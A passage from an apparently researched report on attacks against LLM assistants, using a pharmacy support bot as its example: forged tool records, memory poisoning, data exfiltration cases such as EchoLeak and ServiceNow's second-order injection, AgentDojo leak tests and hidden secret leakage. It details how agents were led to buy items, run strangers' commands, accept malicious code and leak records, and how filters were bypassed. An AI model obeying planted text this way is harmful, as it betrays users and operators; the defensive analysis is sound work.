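The symbol ‖ means that one text is embedded in another, and ≈ means that the two inputs lead to nearly the same output. On the left, the attacker's text is in the e-mail body, where the attacker put it. On the right, it is among the facts that the mail system presents as verified.

The attacker makes part of the body look like the end of one record and the start of another. For example, a ticket to the pharmacy could contain what looks like a second ticket from the head pharmacist, approving the release of an order record. The assistant might then release the record, because the pharmacy's rule is to do so when the head pharmacist approves.

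Ordinary programs reliably block this trick by marking any punctuation inside the body as plain text (called escaping), so a parser that follows exact rules never mistakes it for the edge of a record. A language model relies on resemblance instead of exact rules. Choi and colleagues found that forged records misled GPT-5.2 in 41.8% of attempts even though the software had escaped the punctuation. Forged records that used unrelated symbols in place of the real punctuation worked almost as often.

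The researchers demonstrated three attacks on real products. The first targeted web-browsing agents that number the buttons on a page so the model can choose what to click by number. A product review contained a line that looked like a "read more" button but carried the number of the real purchase button. When a user asked for a summary of the reviews, the agent tried to read more and bought the product instead. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and an open-source agent called Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives buttons random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.

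The other two attacks worked on three programming agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a user asked the agent to apply a fix recommended by the maintainer of a software project. A stranger had posted a comment that contained a forged second comment under a maintainer's name, and the agent ran the stranger's command. In the other, a user asked the agent to review a proposed code change and accept it if it was safe. The description of the change included a forged record of a tool call, which made it look as if the agent had already fetched the code and found something harmless. The agent accepted the malicious code without reading it.

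In all of these cases the agent was still trying to do what the user had asked, which makes the attack hard for the user to notice. The programming agents asked for permission before running commands, but their explanations were based on the same misreading, so the user had little reason to refuse. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have acknowledged the researchers' reports.

In tests on six commercial models from the second half of 2025, forged records succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3% of attempts when the data was in JSON, a common format for records. On web page summaries, the rate was 33.3 to 100%. The researchers also added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo, and 49.1% succeeded against the GPT-5.2 agent that had resisted nearly all planted commands. A filter trained to recognise injected instructions flagged about a third of the planted commands and none of the forgeries.

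Forgeries fail more often when they don't match the expected format. In the tests with JSON, malformed forgeries succeeded 11.8 to 20.0% of the time. Attackers can learn an open-source product's format from its code, or a commercial product's format by running it on their own computer and observing it. The pharmacy's in-house format would be harder to discover, although a format adapted from a public tool might be easy to guess.

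Adding a random code to each field name, which the attacker cannot know, cut the success rate on JSON to 3% or less. In the full agent test, 28.7% of attacks still succeeded. In the successful attacks, the attacker added a whole false item to a list, such as an extra payment in a bank statement, and the agent included it in the total without checking its code. The only defence that stopped every attack was a strict system that tracks which outputs depend on untrusted data. It reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

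### Memory

A planted passage can affect later jobs through the assistant's notes only if the system writes it to memory, keeps it in a usable form and recalls it at the right time, and the model then relies on it.

An outsider usually cannot edit the system's notes, so they have to get the system to write false ones. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how an ordinary user could do this, using an attack called MINJA. The targeted agents save each question along with their own reasoning, and later use the most similar past cases as examples. The attacker asks questions that contain a false premise, such as that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent repeats the premise in its reasoning, and the system saves it. Over several questions, the attacker states less and less of the premise,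 and the agent fills in the rest from its earlier records. The last records contain an ordinary-looking question and poisoned reasoning, so the system readily retrieves them when someone asks a similar question.

The researchers tested agents for shopping, medical records and general knowledge, using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the current version of the paper, an average of 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced poisoned reasoning, and the agent used such reasoning to answer an average of 76.8% of later questions about the victim. These results are usually summarised as an injection success rate above 95% and an attack success rate above 70%. The attack success rate ranged from 57.0% on one set of hospital records to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o. In the shopping and hospital tests, answers to unrelated questions hardly got worse, so an operator who monitored only general quality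 would probably have noticed nothing.

MINJA relies on all users sharing one memory. If the pharmacy keeps separate notes for each customer, an attacker can poison only their own notes unless they take over someone else's account. Dong and colleagues argue that taking over an account is still more feasible than getting the direct access to memory that earlier attacks required.

An attacker can also plant text in an agent's memory without talking to the agent. *MemPoison* (2026) compares ten agents and finds that memories written from tool results or other agents' messages became corrupted more often than those written from users' input. However, *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that one earlier attack through web pages was impractical because it worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which a system that deletes duplicates would prevent.

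How a system stores its memories also affects how easily it can be poisoned. In the *MemPoison* tests, systems that saved passages whole were the most vulnerable, because the attacker's wording survived intact. Summarising passages into notes weakened some of the attacks, and splitting passages into separate facts made the system more resistant. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that systems that save and recall a lot perform better on long tasks but are also easier to poison.

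MINJA's success depends heavily on what else is in memory. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues argued in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) that earlier tests had used idealised conditions, with little or no ordinary content in memory. They ran the attack on a medical records agent using two small models, first with an empty memory and then with six ordinary records in it, two of them about the targeted patient. They also varied how many records the agent recalled for each question.

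| Ordinary records at the start | Records recalled | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six ordinary records were enough to make the attack fail almost every time, because the agent recalled only three records and most of those were ordinary. Sending four attack messages instead of two made no significant difference. But when the agent recalled more records, it recalled poisoned ones again. With Llama, nearly all of the attacker's messages still produced poisoned records when the success rate was zero, so a change of settings could activate the poison already in memory.

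Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital, whose system may hold millions of records. That goes further than their evidence, because they tested only one pair of patients and their agent judged similarity by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one question into another. Dong and colleagues, who used embeddings to compare questions by meaning, had already examined the effect of ordinary records. When they raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital dataset, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on another. For shopping, it barely changed.

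Dong and colleagues suggest that the first dataset differs because its questions are short and similar, so ordinary records easily displace poisoned ones. If they are right, the size of the memory matters less than how many ordinary records resemble the victim's question. A pharmacy assistant would then be fairly safe on questions that customers ask every day, and more exposed on questions about a rare medicine that few have asked about.

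In MINJA's medical example, a doctor or patient who asks about one person ends up with an answer based on someone else's record. At the pharmacy, this would disclose a stranger's order and could lead a customer to take the wrong medicine.

Companies are already trying to influence assistants' memories for advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that businesses were adding buttons to their websites that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prewritten request that asks for the summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different such requests in links sent by e-mail. They came from 31 legitimate businesses in 14 industries, including health and finance, and one of the businesses sold security products. Free software for making these buttons is available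 online.

This method avoids one of the main obstacles to planting instructions in a web page. The request appears in the user's input box, so the assistant receives it as a message from the user rather than as outside content, and so training a model to distrust tool results gives no protection against it.

Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any recommendation changed as a result. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier in its Copilot no longer occur. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

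### How common the attack is outside laboratories

Khodayari and colleagues published the largest count of planted instructions on the web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions. Many matches were tutorials and articles about prompt injection. After reviewing the matches to exclude these, the researchers confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. They collected the rest of their cases through targeted searches of two services that index internet servers.

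Website operators themselves wrote 81% of the instructions in the archive, and visitors added less than 2%, in comments and similar places. In the full collection, the largest group, with 8,894 instructions, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Around 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots. Only 13, on ten websites, were meant to extract secrets or a system prompt. These 13 mainly targeted customer support agents like the pharmacy's.

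Google published a similar study in April 2026. Its researchers searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for known phrases, used Google's Gemini model to judge the intent of each match and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, attempts to keep AI agents away and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. Google described most of the attempts as unsophisticated and found no significant use of the more advanced data theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

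The security company Forcepoint released its own collection of cases in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* presents the two reports together as real-world evidence of the attack. Such collections confirm that people are planting instructions for AI agents, but they can't show how often people do this or succeed.

None of these counts establishes harm, because neither Google nor Khodayari and colleagues traced a planted instruction to a deployed system that obeyed it in normal use. The nearest evidence is a laboratory test by Khodayari and colleagues, in which models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%).

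The counts also exclude most social media and any page behind a login, because Common Crawl omits them. A website can also show planted text only to AI agents and give the archive a clean page. No scan of the public web covers tickets or private e-mail, the pharmacy's main sources of outside text. Searching for typical phrases finds only planted instructions, so it would miss a help article with a false refund limit or a ticket with a forged sender.

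## How a poisoned buffer leaks personal data

A planted passage that changes the model's behaviour can leak personal data only if the system has access to that data during the same job and the data has a route to the attacker. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent into fetching private data and sending it out if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

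Useful assistants tend to meet all three conditions because their work requires it. The pharmacy's assistant has to look up order records, read the questions in tickets and send answers by e-mail. Sometimes a single tool meets all three conditions. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It let an agent read reports that anyone could file on a public project, open the user's private projects and propose code changes that could carry private data out.

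### How the conditions multiply

Let F be the event that the model follows a planted passage, R the event that another customer's record is within reach in that job, and O the event that an outward channel to the attacker is open. The chance that one planted passage causes a leak is then

P(leak) = P(F) × P(R | F) × P(O | F, R)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Each factor counts only the cases that met the earlier conditions. This matters because the conditions can go together. A supervisor's weekly summary of complaints, for instance, might run with access to every order and also with permission to send e-mail.

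Suppose an attacker files 1,000 planted tickets with the pharmacy. The shares below are invented for illustration.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Tickets left |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker files the tickets | | 1,000 |
| Assistant follows the passage | 0.05 | 50 |
| Another customer's record is within reach | 0.5 | 25 |
| An outward channel is open | 0.2 | 5 |

Five leaks in 1,000 tickets is a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, if each ticket leaks independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in 1,000 tickets is 99.3%. In practice the chance would be somewhat lower, because similar tickets tend to leak for the same reason.

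A filter that caught 95% of the passages the assistant would otherwise follow would reduce the expected number of leaks from five to 0.25 and the chance of at least one to 22%. Willison scorns products that advertise such a rate, since in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". The attacker can bring the expected number back to five by filing 20,000 tickets instead of 1,000.

Setting any one factor to zero, by contrast, prevents leaks however many tickets arrive, because the factors are multiplied. If the assistant can read only the orders of the customer who wrote the ticket, the 50 passages it follows leak no other customer's records. Vendors usually rely on this property. Willison lists 14 earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025, and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outward channel. The model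 remains as easy to steer as before, so if the vendor has overlooked a second channel, an attacker can make the same passage work again with a small change.

The factors also depend on the attacker's choices. In tests by Choi and colleagues on an agent based on GPT-5.2, plain planted commands succeeded 0.2% of the time and attacks with forged records succeeded 49.1% of the time. With those rates as the first factor and the other two unchanged, 1,000 tickets would produce 0.2 leaks with plain commands and 49 with forged records. The comparison is rough because Choi and colleagues counted completed attacks, not every passage that the model began to follow.

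### Ways out of the system

The simplest way for personal data to leave the system is in a reply. A reply to a ticket the attacker wrote goes straight to the attacker, but a reply to an employee's question goes to the employee, so the data needs another route to the attacker.

The model can put stolen data in a web address, and when the employee clicks the link, the attacker's server logs the address. Greshake and colleagues used this method against Bing Chat in 2023. An image address works without a click, because a browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page. Agents can also open web addresses themselves. Willison considers the ways to leak data almost limitless, because any tool that can make a web request can pass information to whoever runs the server.

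Some of these requests never pass through the customer's own computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail account. An e-mail contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages in the inbox and visit a web address containing what it had found. Because the agent ran on the provider's servers, the request might not appear in the user's browser or their employer's logs. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There was no sign of real victims.

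The channel may also belong to a different agent from the one that read the planted text. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a case involving Antigravity, Google's programming tool. The security company PromptArmor showed that a poisoned web guide could make the tool's model collect passwords and code from the user's workspace. The model then passed them to a second agent, used for web browsing, which sent them to the attacker's site.

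### EchoLeak, stage by stage

The best-documented case of this kind is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams, Word and other office programs, answers an employee's questions using their mail, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send an employee an e-mail. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one e-mail was enough to get data out. Itay Ravia, who led the team, explains how they got past each safeguard in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025).

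Microsoft's first safeguard was a classifier meant to block planted instructions before they reached Copilot's model. The researchers addressed their instructions to the email's recipient and never mentioned AI. Office mail is full of requests to colleagues, so the classifier did not block the email. Ravia thinks such messages are difficult but not impossible to detect, and blames a shortage of realistic examples for training classifiers.

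The mail then had to reach the context window. Copilot would retrieve it only if it resembled something the employee asked about, and the researchers could not know the question in advance. They wrote a long message covering many routine workplace subjects, assuming that the retrieval software would split it into chunks and compare each chunk with the question separately. Copilot retrieved the mail when they asked about various topics, although Ravia does not report how often. He calls EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee need not open the mail or click on anything, but the employee does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the mail.

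Nothing separated the mail from the company's documents once both were in the model's context. The planted text contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in that context and put it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data that the text should not be able to reach. It is a form of the confused deputy problem. Everything in Copilot's context was exposed, including earlier messages in the chat and any files or mail it had fetched for the answer.

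Copilot's next safeguard removed links to outside websites from the reply before the employee could see them, but it recognised only the usual way of writing a link. Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format its answers, allows several others, and the filter missed them. It missed images written in these other ways too, and the browser would load those without a click.

The browser should have blocked the image, because Microsoft's page had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a browser may load pictures. The list included many of Microsoft's own services but not the attacker's server. The researchers first found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it required the employee to accept an invitation. They then found a Teams address that would fetch a page from any server on request. The browser asked Teams for the picture, and Teams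 contacted the attacker's server at an address that contained the stolen data.

Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, which could have led the employee to the strange e-mail, but the planted text included an instruction not to mention the message. The victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image, according to *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

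Microsoft had tried twice to bring the last factor in the calculation to zero, with the link filter and with the browser policy. The gap in the link filter was enough for a leak if the employee clicked the link, because the browser's image policy did not apply to clicked links. To steal data without a click, the attacker also needed the Teams address, because the browser would otherwise have refused to load the image.

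### The fix, and whether anyone used the flaw

Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and a full fix on Microsoft's servers to May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the overlooked kinds of link and embedded images from incoming outside mail, and that Microsoft reportedly added ways to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. They worked from public information and did not reproduce the attack, so they could not test how well these changes work.

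Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while America's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the official vulnerability record, contains both assessments. They agree that an attacker needed no account and no action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality was high. Microsoft's score is higher because only it includes an effect beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk of altered data.

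There is no sign that criminals used EchoLeak. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft stated in its advisory that no one had exploited it in the wild, and Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that customers were unaffected. The American cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation three days after the advisory. These statements are not fully independent, because Microsoft runs the service and holds most of the logs, and a victim would have had little to notice. Aim Security claims only that it knows of no affected customer. EchoLeak is still firm evidence that an outsider could have taken data from a widely used product.

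Microsoft has since disclosed further flaws in the same assistant. *CVE 2026 42824* concerns a command injection that could disclose information over a network, and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* has the same title as the EchoLeak advisory. Microsoft had fully mitigated both flaws before publication. It did not say whether planted content was the cause, so it is unclear whether they involve the same type of attack.

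### A ticket that enlisted a second agent

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal support tickets, so it closely resembles the pharmacy's system. Its Now Assist feature lets customers run several AI agents, and an agent that cannot finish a task can find another to help. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the software security company AppOmni, tested what happens when the first agent reads a planted ticket.

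He set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One read and categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He created an ordinary user who could file tickets but could not see anyone else's. As that user, he filed a ticket and, in it, he included a request for whichever agent read it to copy the contents of a different ticket into this one, and to seek help from other agents if it could not do so alone.

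Nothing happened until the administrator asked the first agent to categorise the new ticket. The agent read the passage but could not carry out its instructions, so the software found the record-keeping agent, which could. That agent opened the confidential ticket and copied its text into the ordinary user's ticket, where the user could read it.

The leak didn't require an e-mail or web request. A channel counts as outward if it carries data to someone with no right to it, even if that person works for the same company and the data stays in the company's system. In other tests, Costello got agents to e-mail records to an outsider and to give an ordinary user administrator rights. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

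Three default settings made the attack possible. The available language models supported the search for helpers, agents on the same channel automatically joined the same team, and newly published agents were visible to their teammates. Now Assist agents also act by default with the rights of whoever starts the job, in this case the administrator. The software's access rules restricted the ordinary user but did not stop the administrator's agent from following instructions in text that user had written.

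When Costello reported this, ServiceNow replied that the system was behaving as intended. It updated its documentation to explain the risk, but TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that it declined to change the product. Costello agreed that the behaviour was intended and found that worrying. He told The Hacker News (2025) that the problem was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", not a bug in the AI.

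ServiceNow has a point, since customers can change all these settings and the administrator was entitled to read both tickets. But few administrators would expect an agent asked to categorise a ticket to open an unrelated one, and AppOmni says many do not realise that their agents share a team. The demonstration is limited as evidence because Costello chose the configuration himself and gave no success rate, and AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents for this kind of behaviour.

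### Measuring leaks with AgentDojo

Demonstrations show that a leak is possible, but researchers need many tasks and consistent scoring to estimate how often attacks succeed. AgentDojo has become a standard benchmark for this. The original 2024 version has 97 tasks and 629 security tests in four simulated settings: office work, the messaging service Slack, banking and travel. Each setting gives the agent tools and data, and testers can plant text in certain parts of the data. Each test pairs a user's task, such as summarising a bank statement, with an attacker's goal.

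AgentDojo produces three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of tests in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects, despite the planted text. The third score is the attack success rate. Testers need all three because an agent could avoid every leak by refusing to read anything, which would leave it unable to do its job.

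In AgentDojo's original leak tests, the attacker wanted data that was already in the material they had tampered with, such as a security code in an e-mail. A thief at the pharmacy would instead want an order record that the assistant had looked up for some other purpose. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tests this second kind of theft. It uses a fictitious bank whose agent has 11 tools and 16 user tasks. While working, the agent reads a planted message that appears to come from the user and asks it to e-mail certain personal details to an outside address before continuing.

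The researchers wrote four versions of the message, to request the account balance and address, the password alone, the password and balance, or all three. They tried every version with every task on six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced all six.

Most of the models leaked some data in about 20% of the tests, and Llama 4 did in 40%. The attacks also disrupted the agents' work, cutting most models' utility by 15% to 50%. A planted message could therefore harm the bank's customers even when no data leaked.

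### Why passwords leaked less often

Leak rates varied widely with the type of data requested. When the message asked for the balance and address, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 93% of tests and Llama 4 in 55%. When it asked for the password alone, every model except Llama 4 refused every time.

Asking for the password together with something else worked better, partly because Alizadeh and colleagues scored a test as a success for the attacker if any sensitive detail leaked. In several sample replies, the model disclosed the balance but explained that sharing the password would be a security risk. When they counted only passwords, the request for a password and one other detail succeeded on just two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo (18.75% of tests) and Llama 4 (12.5%). With two other details in the request, four of the six models disclosed a password at least once.

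Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that mixing a password with other requests makes it more likely to leak. But with only 16 tasks, the rates of 18.75% and 12.5% represent three leaks and two, a difference of one. GPT-3.5 Turbo also leaked passwords when the request included one extra detail but not when it included two. The difference between passwords and other data is much better supported, and it also appeared in a larger set of tests with other highly sensitive details.

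The researchers think safety training is the likely reason, since the models cited security when they refused. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the replies. In training, models learn to protect passwords, but they write home addresses in letters and forms all the time. Sending either to a stranger was unauthorised here, so the models seem to have reacted to the kind of information and not to who would receive it. If so, this habit would give a pharmacy little protection, because an order record consists of a name, an address and a medicine, all of which an assistant has good reasons to put in e-mails every day.

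The attack's success also depended on the user's task. Alizadeh and colleagues added 32 banking tasks, for a total of 48 in nine categories, and tested GPT-4o on them. The attacks succeeded about 15% of the time on average. The rate was higher when the user had asked for account information or for help with profile and security settings, and lower for payments and transfers. According to the researchers, an attack works better when it resembles the user's task. An agent that is already retrieving personal details needs only one more step to send them to the wrong person.

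The attack worked slightly better when the attacker knew the names of the user and the model. GPT-4o leaked data in 16.8% of tests when the planted message used the correct names, 12.7% when it used no names and 11.1% when it used the wrong names.

### How far simple defences helped

The researchers also tested GPT-4o with four defences supplied by AgentDojo. One put markers around tool results and told the model to ignore instructions inside them. Another used a classifier to look for planted instructions and stop the job if it found any. A third repeated the user's request after every tool result, and the fourth let the model use only the tools it needed for the task.

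On the original 16 tasks, the classifier and the repeated request each reduced the attack success rate to zero, and limiting the tools reduced it to 3.1%. On the 48 tasks, no defence stopped every attack. The classifier and the tool limits brought the rate close to zero, but the repeated request lost most of its effect. The classifier also stopped the agent from completing much of its legitimate work, which it had not done on the smaller set.

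A defence that looked perfect on 16 tasks was mediocre on 48, with the same model and the same style of attack. The attacks were also simple and not designed to get round a particular defence. EchoLeak, which was designed to do that, got past a classifier on a commercial product.

### A test on models from 2026

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tried a much stronger attack on newer models. They built a personal assistant like those now on sale, with the user's notes and memories in its context, and put a random nine-digit American social security number among them. The attacker could exchange messages with the assistant but not see its files. The researchers replaced the fixed message with planted instructions that a second model had learned to write by trial and error. These made the assistant reveal the number in a disguised form.

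They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from February 2026, with ten different numbers and seven context lengths.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gave any of the number when asked directly | 0 of 350 requests | 0 of 350 requests |
| Attacker recovered the first digit | 68 of 70 trials | 62 of 70 trials |
| Attacker recovered all nine digits | 52 of 70 trials | 29 of 70 trials |
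| Number also appeared in plain text | 69 of 70 trials | 0 of 70 trials |

The full number leaked in 74% of trials with Claude and 41% with Gemini, although neither model ever disclosed it on request. Both models treated the number as sensitive, as the older models did with passwords, but this prevented disclosure only when someone asked for it openly.

Claude wrote the number out while working on its disguised answer, so a filter that searched everything the model wrote for nine-digit numbers could have caught most of those leaks, though it would have caught none of Gemini's. Placing the number among more notes made later digits harder to extract from Claude but slightly easier to extract from Gemini, so a long context is not a dependable defence either.

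These rates are not comparable with the 20% that Alizadeh and colleagues found, because Fairoze and colleagues targeted one piece of data on two models, used instructions optimised for it, and had a chance to send a second message. Their result is better read as an estimate of what a skilled and patient attacker can do when the assistant answers their messages. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which the researchers did not test.

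### Secrets in harmless-looking replies

The other half of the study by Fairoze and colleagues involved no planted instructions. The researchers gave eight commercial models a secret number, told them never to reveal it and then made ordinary, unrelated requests. The models refused all 160 direct attempts to get the number. The researchers then used a decoder, a small model they had trained on other outputs of the same system, to try to guess the number from the replies to the ordinary requests.

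The decoder recovered two-digit numbers every time for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it recovered the whole number in 82% of cases for Claude and 44% for Gemini, compared with a one in 10,000 chance by guessing. It did much worse with eight digits, getting at best 41% of individual digits right, compared with 10% by chance. Two of the smaller models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more. These figures are from the most favourable settings the researchers found for each model.

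The likely cause is that a model told to protect a number avoids writing it, even where it would otherwise appear by coincidence. Over many replies, the number's absence forms a pattern. Across the eight models, those that avoided the number more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. That correlation comes mainly from the difference between the two models that did not leak and the six that did, and it does not explain the order among those six.

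Stricter instructions made some models leak more. When the researchers replaced a short confidentiality instruction with a long, emphatic one, the share of digits they recovered from Claude Opus 4.6 rose from about 5%, no better than chance, to 64%. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly. Gemini avoided the number almost completely under every wording, so it leaked under all of them. An operator who responds to a leak by adding sterner warnings to the system prompt could make this type of leak easier.

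The researchers also looked for personal facts, which are closer to what the pharmacy holds. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections from 15 facts about an invented user, such as health conditions and financial events, and asked it to do routine tasks. Their classifier then judged whether each fact had been in the context. It identified 64% of the facts that were present, with false alarms for 32% of those that were absent. A conventional check, in which another model looks for the fact in the text, identified 8% with 2.4% false alarms. At that false alarm rate, the researchers' classifier identified 14%.

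That signal is real but weak for any single customer, and it comes from one invented profile. The number attacks also have practical limits. The attacker must know the secret's length and collect training data in advance, and the researchers assumed that the attacker could identify the model. The system must also have orders to protect that particular value, because a general instruction to be discreet produces no signal the decoder can use. Open-ended conversations leaked almost nothing. For now, planting an instruction would be a far easier way to get the pharmacy's records. But the work exposes a weakness in tests that look for leaks by reading replies, since a reply can depend on a secret without containing any trace a person could recognise. Keeping a record out of the context avoids the problem, because the model's output cannot depend on data the model never received.

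### A leak with no attacker

Personal data can also reach the wrong person because ordinary software mixes up its users. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after people saw titles from strangers' chat histories. In its account of the outage, the company traced the fault to an open-source library that ChatGPT's servers used to fetch user data from a cache (a fast temporary store).

The servers kept a pool of open connections to the cache and shared them between users. On each connection, requests went out and answers came back in order. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed on the connection, and the next request could receive it. Usually the leftover data was the wrong type and caused an error. Sometimes it was the right type but belonged to someone else, and the server sent it to the user making the new request. A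 change that OpenAI made that morning had sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

Besides the chat titles, the fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These included names, e-mail and postal addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI fixed the fault and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it.

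Nobody had planted anything, and the language model was not involved, so training it to resist injected instructions would have made no difference. The check that OpenAI added isolates users from one another. A similar check at the pharmacy would compare the owner of each order record with the customer whose ticket started the job. It would protect against planted requests as well as accidents, but not in jobs that a supervisor starts.

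## How a poisoned buffer leads to breaches of content rules

Checking who owns each order record would not stop the pharmacy's assistant from telling a customer how many tablets to take. That reply leaks no data, and whether it is forbidden depends on whose rules apply.

### Whose rules, and who wants to break them

The assistant works under three sets of rules. The provider's usage policy covers every product built on the model and typically forbids help with weapons, malware or fraud. The operator's rules cover one product. The pharmacy bans dosage advice, for example, but a hospital could reasonably use the same model to help doctors calculate doses. The law applies whatever the provider and the pharmacy have written, and it differs between countries.

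A reply can break one set of rules and comply with the others. If the assistant promises a discount that doesn't exist, it breaks the pharmacy's rules and perhaps consumer law, but the provider is unlikely to object. If someone has planted a recommendation in the assistant's memory, a reply that favours one supplier may break advertising rules without containing anything a safety classifier would flag.

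Most research measures breaches of rules like the provider's. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, sorted harmful questions into 16 categories based on OpenAI's policy. One category is unauthorised practice of law, though they acknowledge that an assistant built on a store of statutes might answer legal questions without breaking any rule. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, left medical and legal advice out of their tests because such categories are often poorly defined and depend heavily on context. Most research therefore doesn't test rules like the pharmacy's dosage rule.

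The user may want the breach, for example a customer who manipulates the chat to get help with malware. Or the user may ask something harmless and get a forbidden reply because of data that a third party planted. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues call the first case misuse enablement, which they define as deliberately getting round technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use, such as a system prompt or safety training. The second is an integrity violation, in which an attacker interferes with a system so that it fails at its intended job and produces the output the attacker wants.

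The taxonomy's categories fit some cases poorly. A planted article that leads the assistant to give dosage advice is an integrity violation, because the assistant fails at its job and an outsider chose the output. But it also gets round a restriction in the system prompt, which is how the taxonomy describes misuse. The taxonomy's index lists only direct prompt injection under misuse, while one of its diagrams appears to include the indirect form. Illegal replies are also hard to classify, since a reply can break the law even if nobody has set up a technical restriction against it. And a customer who innocently asks how many tablets to take wants the forbidden output but isn't attacking anything.

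### Planted instructions against the system prompt

The most direct way to cause a breach is to plant an instruction that contradicts the operator's and hope the model follows it. Vassilev and colleagues describe two weaknesses that let users defeat a model's safety training, and planted text can presumably exploit both. Developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict. Models can also follow requests in many forms that their safety training did not cover, and they may fail to refuse harmful requests in those forms.

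The pharmacy's dosage rule is probably easier to overturn than the provider's policy. A provider that forbids weapons instructions trains the model not to give them, so a planted passage has to overcome that training as well as anything in the system prompt. The dosage rule may exist only as a sentence in the system prompt. If so, a planted passage only has to outweigh that sentence, because the model doesn't generally avoid mentioning doses, which are common in leaflets and textbooks.

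Low attack success rates on agent benchmarks, like the one Choi and colleagues measured for plain commands, are weak evidence that an assistant will follow its content rules. These benchmarks mainly count unauthorised actions, such as payments and e-mails, and would not show whether the assistant had become willing to recommend a dose.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

A model can also learn a pattern from examples in its context, without any instruction. If the context contains several English sentences with French translations, the model will probably translate the next English sentence into French. This is called in-context learning, and developers often use it.

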